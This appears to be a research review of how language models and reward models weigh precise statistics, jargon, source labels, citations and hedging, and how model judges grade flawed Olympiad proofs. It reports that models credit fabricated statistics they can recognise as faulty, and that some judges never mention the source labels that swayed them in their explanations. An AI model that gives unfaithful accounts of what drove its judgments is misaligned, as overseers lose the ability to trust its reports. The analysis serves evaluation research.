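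The view that specificity is a reasonable cue predicts that models will credit precise numbers they can't check and withdraw that credit when they can. Opus and Sonnet come close to this pattern, but Haiku, Qwen and OLMo don't. In the investment scenario, those three gave the impossible interval between 53% and 64% of the credit they gave the valid one. Yet when Pradhan and Goley asked the same models to review the message by itself, each identified the fault at least 95% of the time. This is the experiment's best evidence that a model can credit precise numbers it is able to recognise as faulty.

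### Which source the models chose

A model's estimate might drift towards the analyst's figure without the model trusting the analyst, as people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley removed the request for an estimate and asked which source the model would rely on most. The models named the analyst in these percentages of trials:

| Model | Bare claim | Sound method only | With valid statistics | With invalid statistics | Misplaced jargon with statistics |
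|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 74 | 93 | 90 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 92 | 98 | 90 | 28 |
| Opus 4.5 | 23 | 97 | 99 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7 | 62 | 78 | 76 | 26 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 9 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 78 |
| GPT 5.4 | 36 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 37 |

Pradhan and Goley stress that models chose the analyst with invalid statistics in 76–100% of trials, compared with 7–36% for a bare claim. But the message with invalid statistics also describes a method, and in every model the method description alone accounts for at least three quarters of the gain from the bare claim to valid statistics. A fairer comparison is between a sound method with invalid statistics and the same method with no statistics. Only Haiku and Qwen chose the analyst noticeably more often when the message included the invalid statistics. Opus chose the analyst less often. In the investment scenario, its rate fell from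 94% to 52%, and it named the analyst as the least trustworthy source in 31% of trials, up from none.

Choosing the analyst is also not obviously a mistake. The other sources give little or no account of how they reached their figures, and the investment firm's partner offers only a "read" of the situation. An analyst who studied 2,400 accounts and got the interval wrong may still know more about retention than the partner does. A stricter test would include two analysts with the same method and different estimates, one with a possible interval and one with an impossible one.

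Misplaced jargon did little to help the analyst. Sonnet and GPT 5.4 chose the analyst about as often as when the claim was bare, and Haiku, Opus and Qwen chose the analyst 11 to 19 percentage points more often. In the investment scenario, technical terms make up 15% of the words in the misplaced-jargon message and 7% in the sound one, so these models were not rewarding the amount of jargon. They behaved more like the technically trained readers in Eriksson's study of nonsense equations than like the readers who gave those equations credit.

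OLMo is the exception, choosing the analyst in 78% of trials with misplaced jargon, up from 9%. But its numerical estimates moved much less. The analyst's share of influence on them rose from 17% to 32% in the investment scenario and from 37% to 47% in marketing, far below the 65% and 92% seen when the analyst used a sound method with valid statistics.

The sound messages use a different technique from the misplaced jargon, but they also mention concrete facts, such as 18 months of data, that the jargon leaves out. The models may have favoured the sound messages because the method suited the question or because the messages contained more relevant detail.

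### Finding a fault and acting on it

To learn whether the models could detect the faults at all, Pradhan and Goley gave them the analyst's message alone, told them to act as a statistical reviewer, and asked for any problems. Every model criticised every message, including the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted how often a review identified the specific fault they had planted in the statistics:

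| | Investment | Marketing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 95–100% | 0–15% | 75–97% |
| GPT 5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

Pradhan and Goley say models can detect fabricated statistics but fail to use this ability when they weigh several sources. That fits the investment scenario but not the marketing one, where the models mostly couldn't detect the fault even when they were looking for it.

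The measure also counts only the invalid messages, so it can't distinguish a model that recognises an impossible interval from one that complains about every number. We would also need to know how often the model calls the valid interval too narrow. Some of the investment reviews, though, leave little doubt that the model recognised the problem. Opus worked out the standard error, gave the correct interval of 73.3–76.7%, and concluded that the reported one was about 50 times too narrow.

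The models rarely questioned the invalid statistics in the chat. Pradhan and Goley used another language model to classify the reasoning that five of the models wrote before answering, leaving out GPT 5.4 because OpenAI doesn't reveal its reasoning. The five models questioned the statistics in 12–29% of trials in the investment scenario and in less than 7% in the other two scenarios.

Models often endorsed the analyst even after flagging the problem. In the investment scenario, about half to three quarters of the traces that questioned the statistics then endorsed the source. In one, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and the p-value "suspiciously precise", then described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and answered 75%. OLMo raised the possibility of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a striking result) but continued because the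 user had provided the data. Qwen flagged a possible error, then assumed there was none.

The classifying model applied the label "endorses" to 92 of 100 traces that Pradhan and Goley sampled from the whole experiment, so endorsement was close to the default. The lower rate of half to three quarters when a model noticed the problem suggests that noticing it did reduce trust, though not by enough. However, the classifier agreed only moderately with a human about which traces questioned the statistics. In one supposed marketing example, Sonnet also discusses an interval of 3.797–3.803%, which appears in none of the marketing messages and may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

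Some of the endorsements are also defensible. In that same example, Sonnet relied mainly on the analyst's estimate but warned that the stated uncertainty might be too low. This is sensible, since an estimate may still be about right when its interval is too narrow. The responses from Opus, OLMo and Qwen are harder to defend, because each doubted the statistics behind the analyst's figure and then adopted that exact figure.

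Letting the models reason before they answered didn't help. Pradhan and Goley ran the three Claude models and Qwen with reasoning on and off, and found the same pattern both ways. They say the index for invalid statistics was always within 0.03 of the index for valid ones, although Sonnet's gap is 0.08 in their own baseline figures.

### Telling the models to check

Pradhan and Goley tried adding three instructions. The first was to think carefully and evaluate the sources critically. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third was to go through a checklist (whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether a correlation exceeded known limits, and whether the method suited the study) and give less weight to any source that failed.

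The general advice to think critically barely changed trust in invalid statistics. For the other two instructions, the table shows how much more the models followed the analyst when the statistics were valid than when they were not, measured as a difference in the index. A larger difference means better discernment.

| Model | No added instruction | Check consistency | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
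| Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction produced selective discernment, and that even the checklist led only to blanket scepticism. Their standard is demanding, since it requires a clear fall in trust in invalid statistics without any fall in trust in valid ones. Measured by the gap in the table, discernment improved with the checklist in all six models, and the average rose from 0.04 to 0.18. GPT 5.4 came closest to meeting the stricter standard, as its index fell by 0.22 for invalid statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones.

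The improvement came with drawbacks that varied by model. Sonnet's index for valid statistics fell from 0.72 to 0.42, so it discarded a lot of good evidence along with the bad. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave more weight to valid statistics but no less to invalid ones. Qwen's index for invalid statistics rose from 0.24 to 0.36, so made-up figures would have misled it more easily after the checklist than before.

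Pradhan and Goley point out that the checklist is also an unusually favourable test, because whoever wrote it knew what kinds of fault to expect. The instruction to check consistency is closer to what an ordinary user might write, and Opus was the only model it clearly helped.

### Inside two of the models

Pradhan and Goley looked for the source of this behaviour in the internal states of Qwen and OLMo, whose weights are public. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which each of its layers revises. A probe is a simple test of whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information.

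To build a probe for method, the researchers recorded the model's internal state at the end of many chats, before it began to reason. They averaged the states for sound methods and for misplaced jargon, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new chat's score is how far its state lies along that direction. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen chat of one kind outscores one of the other kind, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising one scenario's wording.

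The method probe scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A similar probe for whether statistics were valid scored 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. When the models read the analyst's message alone, validity probes scored 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models register invalid numbers when they read the message alone, and that this signal is suppressed when they have several sources to weigh.

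This inference is weaker than it looks, because some of the isolated probes got the order backwards. A probe trained on the health scenario and tested on the investment one placed every valid message on the invalid side and vice versa. Pradhan and Goley counted this as perfect separation, reasoning that the models might represent different kinds of fault in opposite directions. But the invalid message contains a tiny p-value in the investment and marketing scenarios, and an unusually large correlation in the health scenario. A probe that responded only to the size of the numbers, not to validity, could produce the same reversal.

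"Suppressed" is also too strong for the results in the chat. A validity probe trained and tested within the investment scenario scored 0.995 in OLMo, even with all four sources present, so the difference between the two intervals remained in the model's internal state. The models seem to lack a representation of invalid statistics that works across subjects, and the isolated results don't establish that they ever had one.

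The evidence from the method probe is stronger. The probe still worked after Pradhan and Goley removed either length or the number of technical terms from the data, so it wasn't merely responding to one of these. They acknowledge that it may instead track whether a technique suits the study. If so, the models respond to more than how expert the text sounds, because judging whether a method fits a question is part of evaluating the evidence.

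A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Pradhan and Goley turned to causal tracing. They first ran the model normally and noted its estimate. They then scrambled its representation of the analyst's supporting text, which changed the estimate. Finally, they restored the original values in one part of the model at a time to see which parts brought the original estimate back.

Restoring the analyst's text in Qwen's early layers brought back most of the original estimate, so the text affects the answer. By the later layers, the relevant information had moved to the position where the model writes its answer. Valid and invalid statistics produced nearly identical curves. A separate analysis estimated how much each component of Qwen pushed the answer towards the analyst. Several components pushed less when the method was misplaced jargon, but none pushed back against invalid statistics.

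The analyst's text also had much less effect once two other sources agreed with the analyst. Pradhan and Goley see a security risk in this, since a persuasive fake would have the most influence when the other sources all disagree with it. The index can't show this drop in influence, because agreement moves the consensus closer to the analyst and leaves a smaller gap to measure. The tracing results are better evidence for it.

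The tracing forced the models to answer immediately and examined only the first digit, so it shows their initial leaning rather than their conclusion after reasoning. Most of it concerns Qwen, which followed the analyst least of the six models and treated valid and invalid statistics identically from the start. We can't assume that Opus or Sonnet, which did discount the impossible interval, work the same way internally.

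### Where the habit could come from

Pradhan and Goley suggest that the habit begins with the text that models learn from. In published work, the vocabulary of careful analysis usually accompanies careful analysis, so a model can learn to associate the two. Published statistics are almost always consistent with the study they describe, so the text contains few impossible intervals from which a model could learn to recognise one. Later training doesn't teach this either, because a typical maths problem requires the model to reason from the given numbers, not question them.

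They tested part of this account on OLMo 3, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then reward it for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. The table gives differences in the index after each stage.

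| After this stage | Sound method over misplaced jargon | Valid over invalid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference training | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.61 | 0.06 |

OLMo already had the weakness after supervised fine-tuning, so neither preference training nor reinforcement learning created it. This counts against the explanation that models pick up the habit from people who prefer answers that look rigorous. The pull of a sound method with valid statistics over a bare claim fell from 0.61 to 0.50 after preference training. People's preferences may still have influenced the example answers used for fine-tuning. Without a version of OLMo from before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether those examples or the original training text contributed more.

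Reinforcement learning helped OLMo distinguish sound methods from misplaced jargon, and OLMo also got slightly better at distinguishing valid from invalid statistics. After each of the last two stages, the gap between valid and invalid statistics is too large to put down to chance. Pradhan and Goley propose, but haven't tried, training models on problems whose premises are sometimes false, so that a model has to check the numbers to get the answer right.

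## The case that other cues explain the effect

In ordinary writing, precise claims are usually sourced, fairly long, confident in tone and clearly relevant to the question. A model that relied only on these other cues would still rate precise claims as correct more often than vague ones.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of claims that have a citation and 40% of claims that don't, however precise they are. If 70% of specific claims have a citation and only 20% of vague ones do, the judge accepts

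0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of the specific claims, and

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% of the vague ones.

The model seems to favour specific claims by 20 points, but the gap disappears if we compare cited claims only with other cited claims, and uncited claims only with other uncited claims.

On this view, models are swayed by relevance, source labels, citations, length, confident wording or fit with their priors. Pradhan and Goley's experiment gives this some support. Misplaced jargon had little effect on most of their models, and the persuasive messages describing a sound method also mentioned where the data came from.

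### Jargon and vagueness in reward models

In June 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much five features influence reward models and model judges: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer twice, first exaggerating the feature and then removing it, and they compared the two rewrites.

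Four reward models scored both versions, and three general models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) acted as judges. Three people also compared the versions in each pair. The study then reports two figures for each feature:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

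A model that matched people perfectly would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people. That skew need not be 50%, since people may have good reason to prefer lists or dislike jargon.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is just under half but far above the 20.9% for people. They preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, also far more often than people did. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list formatting, which people liked too.

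The jargon figure is worse than it looks. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed in

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49% of pairs.

The actual rate was slightly higher, so a reward model's preference would not have been useful for predicting which version people preferred. But people's preferences weren't a firm standard either, since the reported agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about a third of the jargon pairs that had a clear majority.

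Skew also doesn't measure the size of a preference. A reward model that added a tiny bonus for each technical term would score the jargon version higher in every pair that differed only in jargon, giving a skew of 100%. A developer therefore can't use the figures to predict how strongly a reward model would push another model towards jargon during training.

The three general models had the same trouble with vagueness, and they differed most from human preferences on vagueness and length. They also preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 75–85% of pairs, while people split about evenly.

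### Why a taste for vagueness matters

If models preferred specific answers for being specific, they should have rejected the vague versions. A text can be full of jargon and still be vague. A model that favors answers that sound expert or comprehensive could accept both the jargon and the vagueness.

The vagueness pairs do not isolate specificity, because they also compare breadth with depth. Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to touch on a wide range of topics without detail in the vague version, and to cover the single most relevant topic in depth, at about the same length, in the other. In the example they print, the vague answer is also a list of eight headed topics, and reward models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs.

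The question in that example is how researchers have studied a certain kind of computer-generated question. Someone who asks that may well want an overview. The three raters who preferred the deeper answers also wrote the study, and they did the rating themselves because the subject needed expertise. They agreed with each other more than the people who rated jargon did, but they also knew what the study was about.

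A preference for the vague answer also doesn't mean that the model judged it to be true. The judges were asked which response was better, and the study didn't establish whether either version was true. By the conjunction rule, an answer that commits to less is more likely to be entirely correct, so a judge that scored answers only on avoiding errors might reasonably choose the vague one. Although the study is good evidence about what reward models would train another model to write, it is weak evidence about which claims they judge to be true.

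### From training data to taste

All four reward models learned from the same collection of human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it and found that when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In the formula that links scores to choices, this corresponds to a score advantage of

ln(0.544 ÷ 0.456) ≈ 0.18

for the answer with jargon, if the answers are otherwise equal on average. For list formatting, people chose the formatted answer 65.5% of the time.

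In ordinary data, people slightly favoured answers with jargon, but when the study changed little except the jargon, they rejected it in about four pairs out of five. This is most likely because jargon in ordinary data comes with other things people value, such as knowledge of the subject. The study also suggests that people may notice jargon more when it is the main difference between two answers. Either way, a reward model trained on the ordinary choices may learn to credit jargon, even though people usually reject it when little else differs.

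To test a remedy, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to only the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs taught the models to associate the feature with rejected answers. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. The changes for length, list formatting and agreement with the user were small enough to be due to chance, and miscalibration rose for the last two.

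Even the improvement on jargon may reflect only a lower overall preference for it. After retraining, the models preferred the jargon version in about 22% of pairs, close to the human rate of 21%. If two judges preferred jargon at those rates but their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about a third of pairs. The retrained models disagreed with people at least that often, so there is no sign that they had learned which jargon people dislike.

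The retraining shows that changing the data can change the preference, but it doesn't prove that the original data created it, since some of it may have come from earlier training.

### Hedged answers

Researchers have separated preference from belief most clearly for one cue, confident wording. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, wrote short answers to 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each answer had a plain version and a hedged one that added words such as "I think" or "probably". Both versions named the same thing, so they were equally specific.

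The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the correct answer for reference. When it graded answers one at a time, it accepted 99.8% of the correct plain answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones. When it was asked whether a correct plain answer or a correct hedged one was more correct, with ties allowed, it chose the plain one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and never chose the hedged one.

In the paired comparison, the judge identified both answers as correct and used confidence to choose between them. A study that used only this comparison would have wrongly concluded that hedging nearly always makes the judge trust an answer less. In another 1,280 pairs, the judge preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one only twice.

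EMBER, an earlier benchmark, found that judges penalise hedged answers even when they mark them one at a time. Datta and Baitalik found the same penalty in a pilot, where the judge accepted 95% of correct plain answers but 60% of correct hedged ones. Much of that penalty came from unnatural Hindi sentences that the judge could have misread, and it vanished once they repaired the wording. Their final result covers one small model that always had the reference answer. A judge without a reference might still treat a hedge as evidence that the answer is wrong, which would sometimes be justified.

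### Relevance to the question

Before 2025, the best-known evidence for this view concerned relevance. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages with conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", told it to use only those passages, and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate is how often the model gave the answer that passage supported, across many pairings.

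They then edited the passages that supported "yes". Some edits changed the style by adding scientific references, technical language or confidence. Others made the passage more relevant, in one case just by adding "The following text is about the question" and the question to the top. For comparison, they also tried adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while style edits made little difference or lowered them.

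A sentence that repeats the question is not evidence for either answer, which makes it a strong example of a superficial cue. The result for technical language is less certain. The longest run of words shared with the question averaged about 2.4 words in passages edited only to add contact details, and 2.0 in passages rewritten in technical language. The technical rewrite probably replaced some of the question's words, so it may have made the passages seem less relevant as well as more expert.

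Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate the credibility of passages from one to five. The ratings had little connection with the passages' win rates, so even in this experiment it is unclear which measure better reflects what the models believe. The models date from 2023. GPT-4, the strongest of them, was the only one whose choices didn't follow a passage's similarity to the question, although that analysis covered only 38 passages.

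Newer models seem to judge relevance by more than shared words, but not as experts do. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell. The models received real experimental results one by one and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true after each. On average, supporting results raised the estimates and contrary results lowered them. In the drug experiments, however, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries, which were only indirectly related to the hypothesis, and too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way.

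### Physics words from the wrong speaker

The effect of technical language on a claim's credibility can also depend on who is speaking. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six models to rate meaningless statements from 1 to 7. Two were in New Age language, and two kept the same sentence structure but used physics terms. For example, "It is in evolving that we are re-energized" became "It is in renormalizing that we are stabilized". The prompt attributed each statement to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader.

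Each model gave ratings both as itself and in the role of real survey participants, giving twelve comparisons. With the New Age wording, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible than the physicist in ten comparisons and equally credible in the other two. With the physics wording, they rated the physicist as more credible in ten. In an earlier study, people rated the physicist 0.64 points higher on the New Age statements, the opposite of the models' preference. There are no human ratings of the physics statements.

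The physics vocabulary lowered the spiritual leader's rating more than it raised the physicist's. The spiritual leader's rating fell in every comparison, by between 0.4 and 4.6 points. The physicist's rose in ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.9. If technical words increased trust by themselves, both ratings should have risen. The models seem to have responded to whether the words suited the speaker. This may also explain why Pradhan and Goley's analyst gained most from describing a method that suited an analyst's job.

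Guan used two statements of each kind, which is enough to establish that this reversal happens, but not how widely. The 301 repetitions add little when a model answers as itself, because the same few prompts are reused each time. Two of the models gave the physicist the lowest possible rating for the New Age statements on every trial.

### Labels and citations

Source labels are easy to test because the tester can attach them without changing the claim's wording. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, showed judges two answers to the same question, followed by an invented remark about each, such as that a human expert had written it. They then swapped the remarks and measured how much more often the judge chose an answer when it had the more favorable remark.

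GPT-4o chose an explanation 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as written by an expert and the other answer's author was unknown. The advantage was 7 points when the explanation was labelled only as written by a human. Labelling an answer as from 2025 instead of 1950 gave it a 30-point advantage. GPT-4o never mentioned these labels when explaining its choices. In creative writing, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B favoured stories by "educated" authors by 74 points but mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons. A developer who reads a model's explanations to learn what influenced its choices could therefore miss the cause.

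Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects with no consistent direction, so these models from 2024 and 2025 weren't responding to just any remark. The labels with large effects often carry real information. An explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert's is more likely to be right. Like precision, a label can be a sensible cue for a judge that can't check the answer, though it misleads the judge when it is false.

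Newspaper names have a similar effect on models that read images as well as text. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), the name at the top of a page affected credibility ratings about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the content did. The models could read the content, and a one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates the effect of the source by using conflicting facts that are equally plausible. Models preferred information from institutions, but repeating information from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

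The effect of citations is harder to interpret. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, paired true and false claims with real and invented citations, and compared each pairing with the claim alone. Another model graded the answers for false content. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models tested, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven.

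The pattern doesn't fit well with the study's description of it as deference to authority. A model that deferred to citations should have accepted more true claims when they had one, and so made fewer errors on them. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini made more errors on true claims with a citation. They made fewer on false claims with an invented citation, by about 7 points in Haiku and 14 in Llama. This suggests that a citation made these three models more suspicious of true and false claims alike. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which looks more like general confusion than either trust or suspicion.

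The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference, which also counts against deference. Some of the errors may also come from the grading. The grading model had information about which citations were invented, and it may have marked down an answer that accepted a true claim but repeated its fake source. For general knowledge, where the errors were most frequent, even the "real" citations came from papers on unrelated subjects, so a model that detected the mismatch had a reason to object.

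### Judges that reject precise truths

Some judges give a precise claim no credit unless it has a source. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, studied models that learn new facts from users, where a judge decides which claims to accept. Many of the claims gave an invented person's birthplace, profession, language, instrument or sport. Others were about real facts, either altered to make a lie or updated to a new value that was true in the experiment. For some of the true claims, the judge's prompt also included a sentence from a source and a statement that the source was correct.

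The table shows how often two judges accepted each kind of claim.

| Claim | Phi-4 (14B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| True update to a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True update to a known fact, no source | 4% | 1% |
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |

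All these claims are short and definite, yet acceptance ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the source and on what the judge already believed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much the same way, approving about 1% of the lies but rejecting almost every true claim that had no source.

Rejecting an unsupported claim about a stranger is defensible, especially when the only choices are "true" and "false". Rejecting an update from a source described in the prompt as reliable is harder to defend. When the judges did this, they gave their own beliefs more weight than the evidence. The same tendency protects them against lies about things they know, since lies and genuine updates both contradict their beliefs.

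A second experiment by Guan found that prior belief also limits how far a reliable speaker can persuade a model. In an invented village, one man had forecast the river correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Models then rated explanations of local events, such as whether a summer fever came from the goat pens on the east bank or from the spirits of the burial ground there. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the better forecaster endorsed it. The difference was at most 6 points for explanations that involved spirits.

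The two explanations are about equally detailed, so detail can't account for the gap. Part of the reason may be that the models assigned spirits almost no probability to begin with. But the gap remained in four of those five models when the prompt included the statement that everyone in the village knew spirits were real.

### Which studies held specificity fixed?

Most of these results are compatible with the view that precision or apparent rigour matters, because a study that holds specificity fixed cannot measure its effect.

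| Study | What changed | Was specificity fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Marioriyad and colleagues | The label on an unchanged answer | Yes |
| Datta and Baitalik | Hedged or plain wording | Yes |
| Guan, statements | Vocabulary and speaker | Yes, since every statement was meaningless |
| Khurana and colleagues | The citation | Yes for the claim, but the citation adds names and dates |
| Metales and Grabenheinrich | Source, truth and familiarity | Roughly |
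| Wan and colleagues | Style or relevance | Intended, but the rewriting model could change it |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, jargon | Technical terms | Only partly, since a term can name a mechanism |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, vagueness | Specificity and breadth | No |

The strongest conclusion from the first two studies is that other cues can sway a verdict. To show that those cues explain a preference for specific claims, researchers would instead have to vary specificity, keep the other cues equal, and find that the preference disappears. The vagueness pairs come closest to this test. The two versions were approximately equal in length, and the reward models tended to favour the less specific one. But the versions also differed in breadth, and they were compared on which was better rather than which was true.

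Pradhan and Goley's comparison of valid and invalid statistics can't show whether other cues explain the effect either. A model that responded only to source, tone and length would trust the two messages equally, and so would a model that gave weight to numbers because they looked rigorous.

The comparison between a method with statistics and the same method without them is more useful, although the statistics make the message longer as well as more specific. Length can't explain the whole gain, since the impossible interval also made the investment message longer but didn't sway Opus or Sonnet. Length could still explain the gain for Haiku, Qwen and OLMo. A control message with the same number of extra words and no figures would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

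Relevance and fit are the strongest candidates to explain the rest of the analyst's effect on the models, because a suitable method influenced them far more than misplaced jargon did. But these cues are only partly superficial. Although repeating the question at the top of a page adds no evidence, using a method that can answer the question makes the result more likely to be right.

A more direct test could use the GPS clocks. A judge could rate the credibility of two false claims, "the clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day" and "the clocks lose a small amount of time each day", with the same speaker, tone and length, and no citation. If it rated them equally, but rated the first higher when a citation was added to it, the other cues would explain the effect. If it rated the first higher even without the citation, they wouldn't.

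## How model judges grade flawed proofs and code

A proof can cite a real theorem and state it correctly even though the theorem doesn't apply. An expert can usually tell whether it applies, so mathematics is a good way to test whether a judge has checked a technical claim or only recognised it. Software can also check a proof, but only after someone rewrites it in a formal language, and most people write proofs in prose.

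### A real theorem applied to the wrong graph

Hall's theorem is about matching people to items. Suppose several people each have a list of items they would accept. By the theorem, everyone can receive a different acceptable item exactly when

|N(S)| ≥ |S| for every group S of those people,

where N(S) is the set of items that at least one person in S would accept. In other words, no group has fewer acceptable items between them than it has members. Mathematicians draw this as a graph, with a line from each person to each item that person would accept.

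One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad calls for this theorem. Cupcakes are arranged in a circle, and each of n people gives every cupcake a score of zero or more. Each person can divide the circle into n runs of consecutive cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets a portion worth at least 1 to them.

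A correct solution takes the runs of cupcakes from one person's division of the circle and draws a line from each person to every run worth at least 1 to them. A flawed solution instead draws lines to single cupcakes worth at least 1. Suppose there are two people and four cupcakes, and both people score every cupcake 0.5. Each person can cut the circle into two pairs worth 1 each, so the problem's condition holds, and giving each person two cupcakes solves it. But no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone, so the flawed solution's graph has no lines. Hall's theorem can't be used to match anyone to a cupcake, and the later steps that rely on the match are unsupported.

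Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on errors like this one in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* Their Trojan-Bench set has 48 solutions to six Olympiad problems. They inserted errors into correct solutions and had two experts grade the results from 0 to 7. The judges then graded each solution up to 16 times, with a correct solution and a marking scheme to refer to. In three cases involving Hall's theorem, the experts gave a grade of 0, but GPT-5 Mini (2025) averaged 5.6, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) averaged 5.25, and Kimi K2.5 (2026) gave full marks every time.

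The marking scheme has separate lines for defining the graph, applying Hall's theorem, and reducing the problem to a smaller one. GPT-5 Mini gave no points for the graph, then gave partial credit for Hall's theorem while noting that this step relied on the wrong graph. If the three lines were worth 2, 2 and 3 points, a judge that marked each line in isolation would deduct only the 2 points for the graph and award 5, while a judge that checked whether the later steps still held despite the first mistake would award 0.

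Ospanov and colleagues suggest that smaller models match words, awarding points when, for example, a line of the scheme and the proof both mention Hall's theorem. They add that larger models follow an error through the rest of the proof, but Gemini 3 Pro, one of the three judges above, is a large model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of their examples of larger models, also overgraded the 48 solutions by an average of at least 1 point per solution, rounded to the nearest point.

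Giving such a proof no marks is partly a convention. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study of university-level proofs, includes an expert rubric for a different problem that gives half marks to a solution that invokes Hall's theorem but models the graph incorrectly. Ospanov and colleagues chose to deduct more for errors in fundamental steps. They mention that the 2026 Olympiad's marking scheme spells out such deductions, which suggests that the 2025 scheme left them to the marker. A judge that gave some credit for the later steps may therefore have followed its instructions.

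Full marks are harder to defend. Kimi K2.5 called the graph "a viable reformulation" when it graded the solution with the scheme, but listed the graph first among the major errors when it graded the same solution without the scheme.

### The same judge with and without a marking scheme

Without the scheme or the correct solution, Kimi K2.5 gave that solution an average of 0.7, and GPT-5 Mini gave its own Hall's theorem case 0.75. On a different problem, GPT-5 Mini objected that a key inequality had no clear derivation. With the scheme, it called the same step "clear and valid" and gave 7 out of 7 in every attempt, although the experts gave 1. These models could find the flaws, much as the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment could recognise an impossible interval when they reviewed it alone.

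Ospanov and colleagues picked these cases because the gaps were unusually large. A proof that deserves 0 also makes a judge seem more lenient than it is, since any grading error can only raise the score.

They then tried a different grading method with Gemini 3 Pro. The model wrote the best case it could for each grade from 0 to 7, then rated in separate calls how well each case held up against the proof. Gemini's case for giving the Hall's theorem solution a 0 included the sentence "Applying a valid theorem to an invalid, broken graph earns no points," and the solution received a 0. Across the whole set, the method cut Gemini's average over-marking from about 1.4 points to 0.3.

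Some of that improvement comes from a rule that breaks ties by choosing the lower grade. With Qwen3.5-27B, the same method gave grades that were about 1 point too low on average. Still, a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings by Gemini was no more accurate than a single grading, because the gradings usually agreed.

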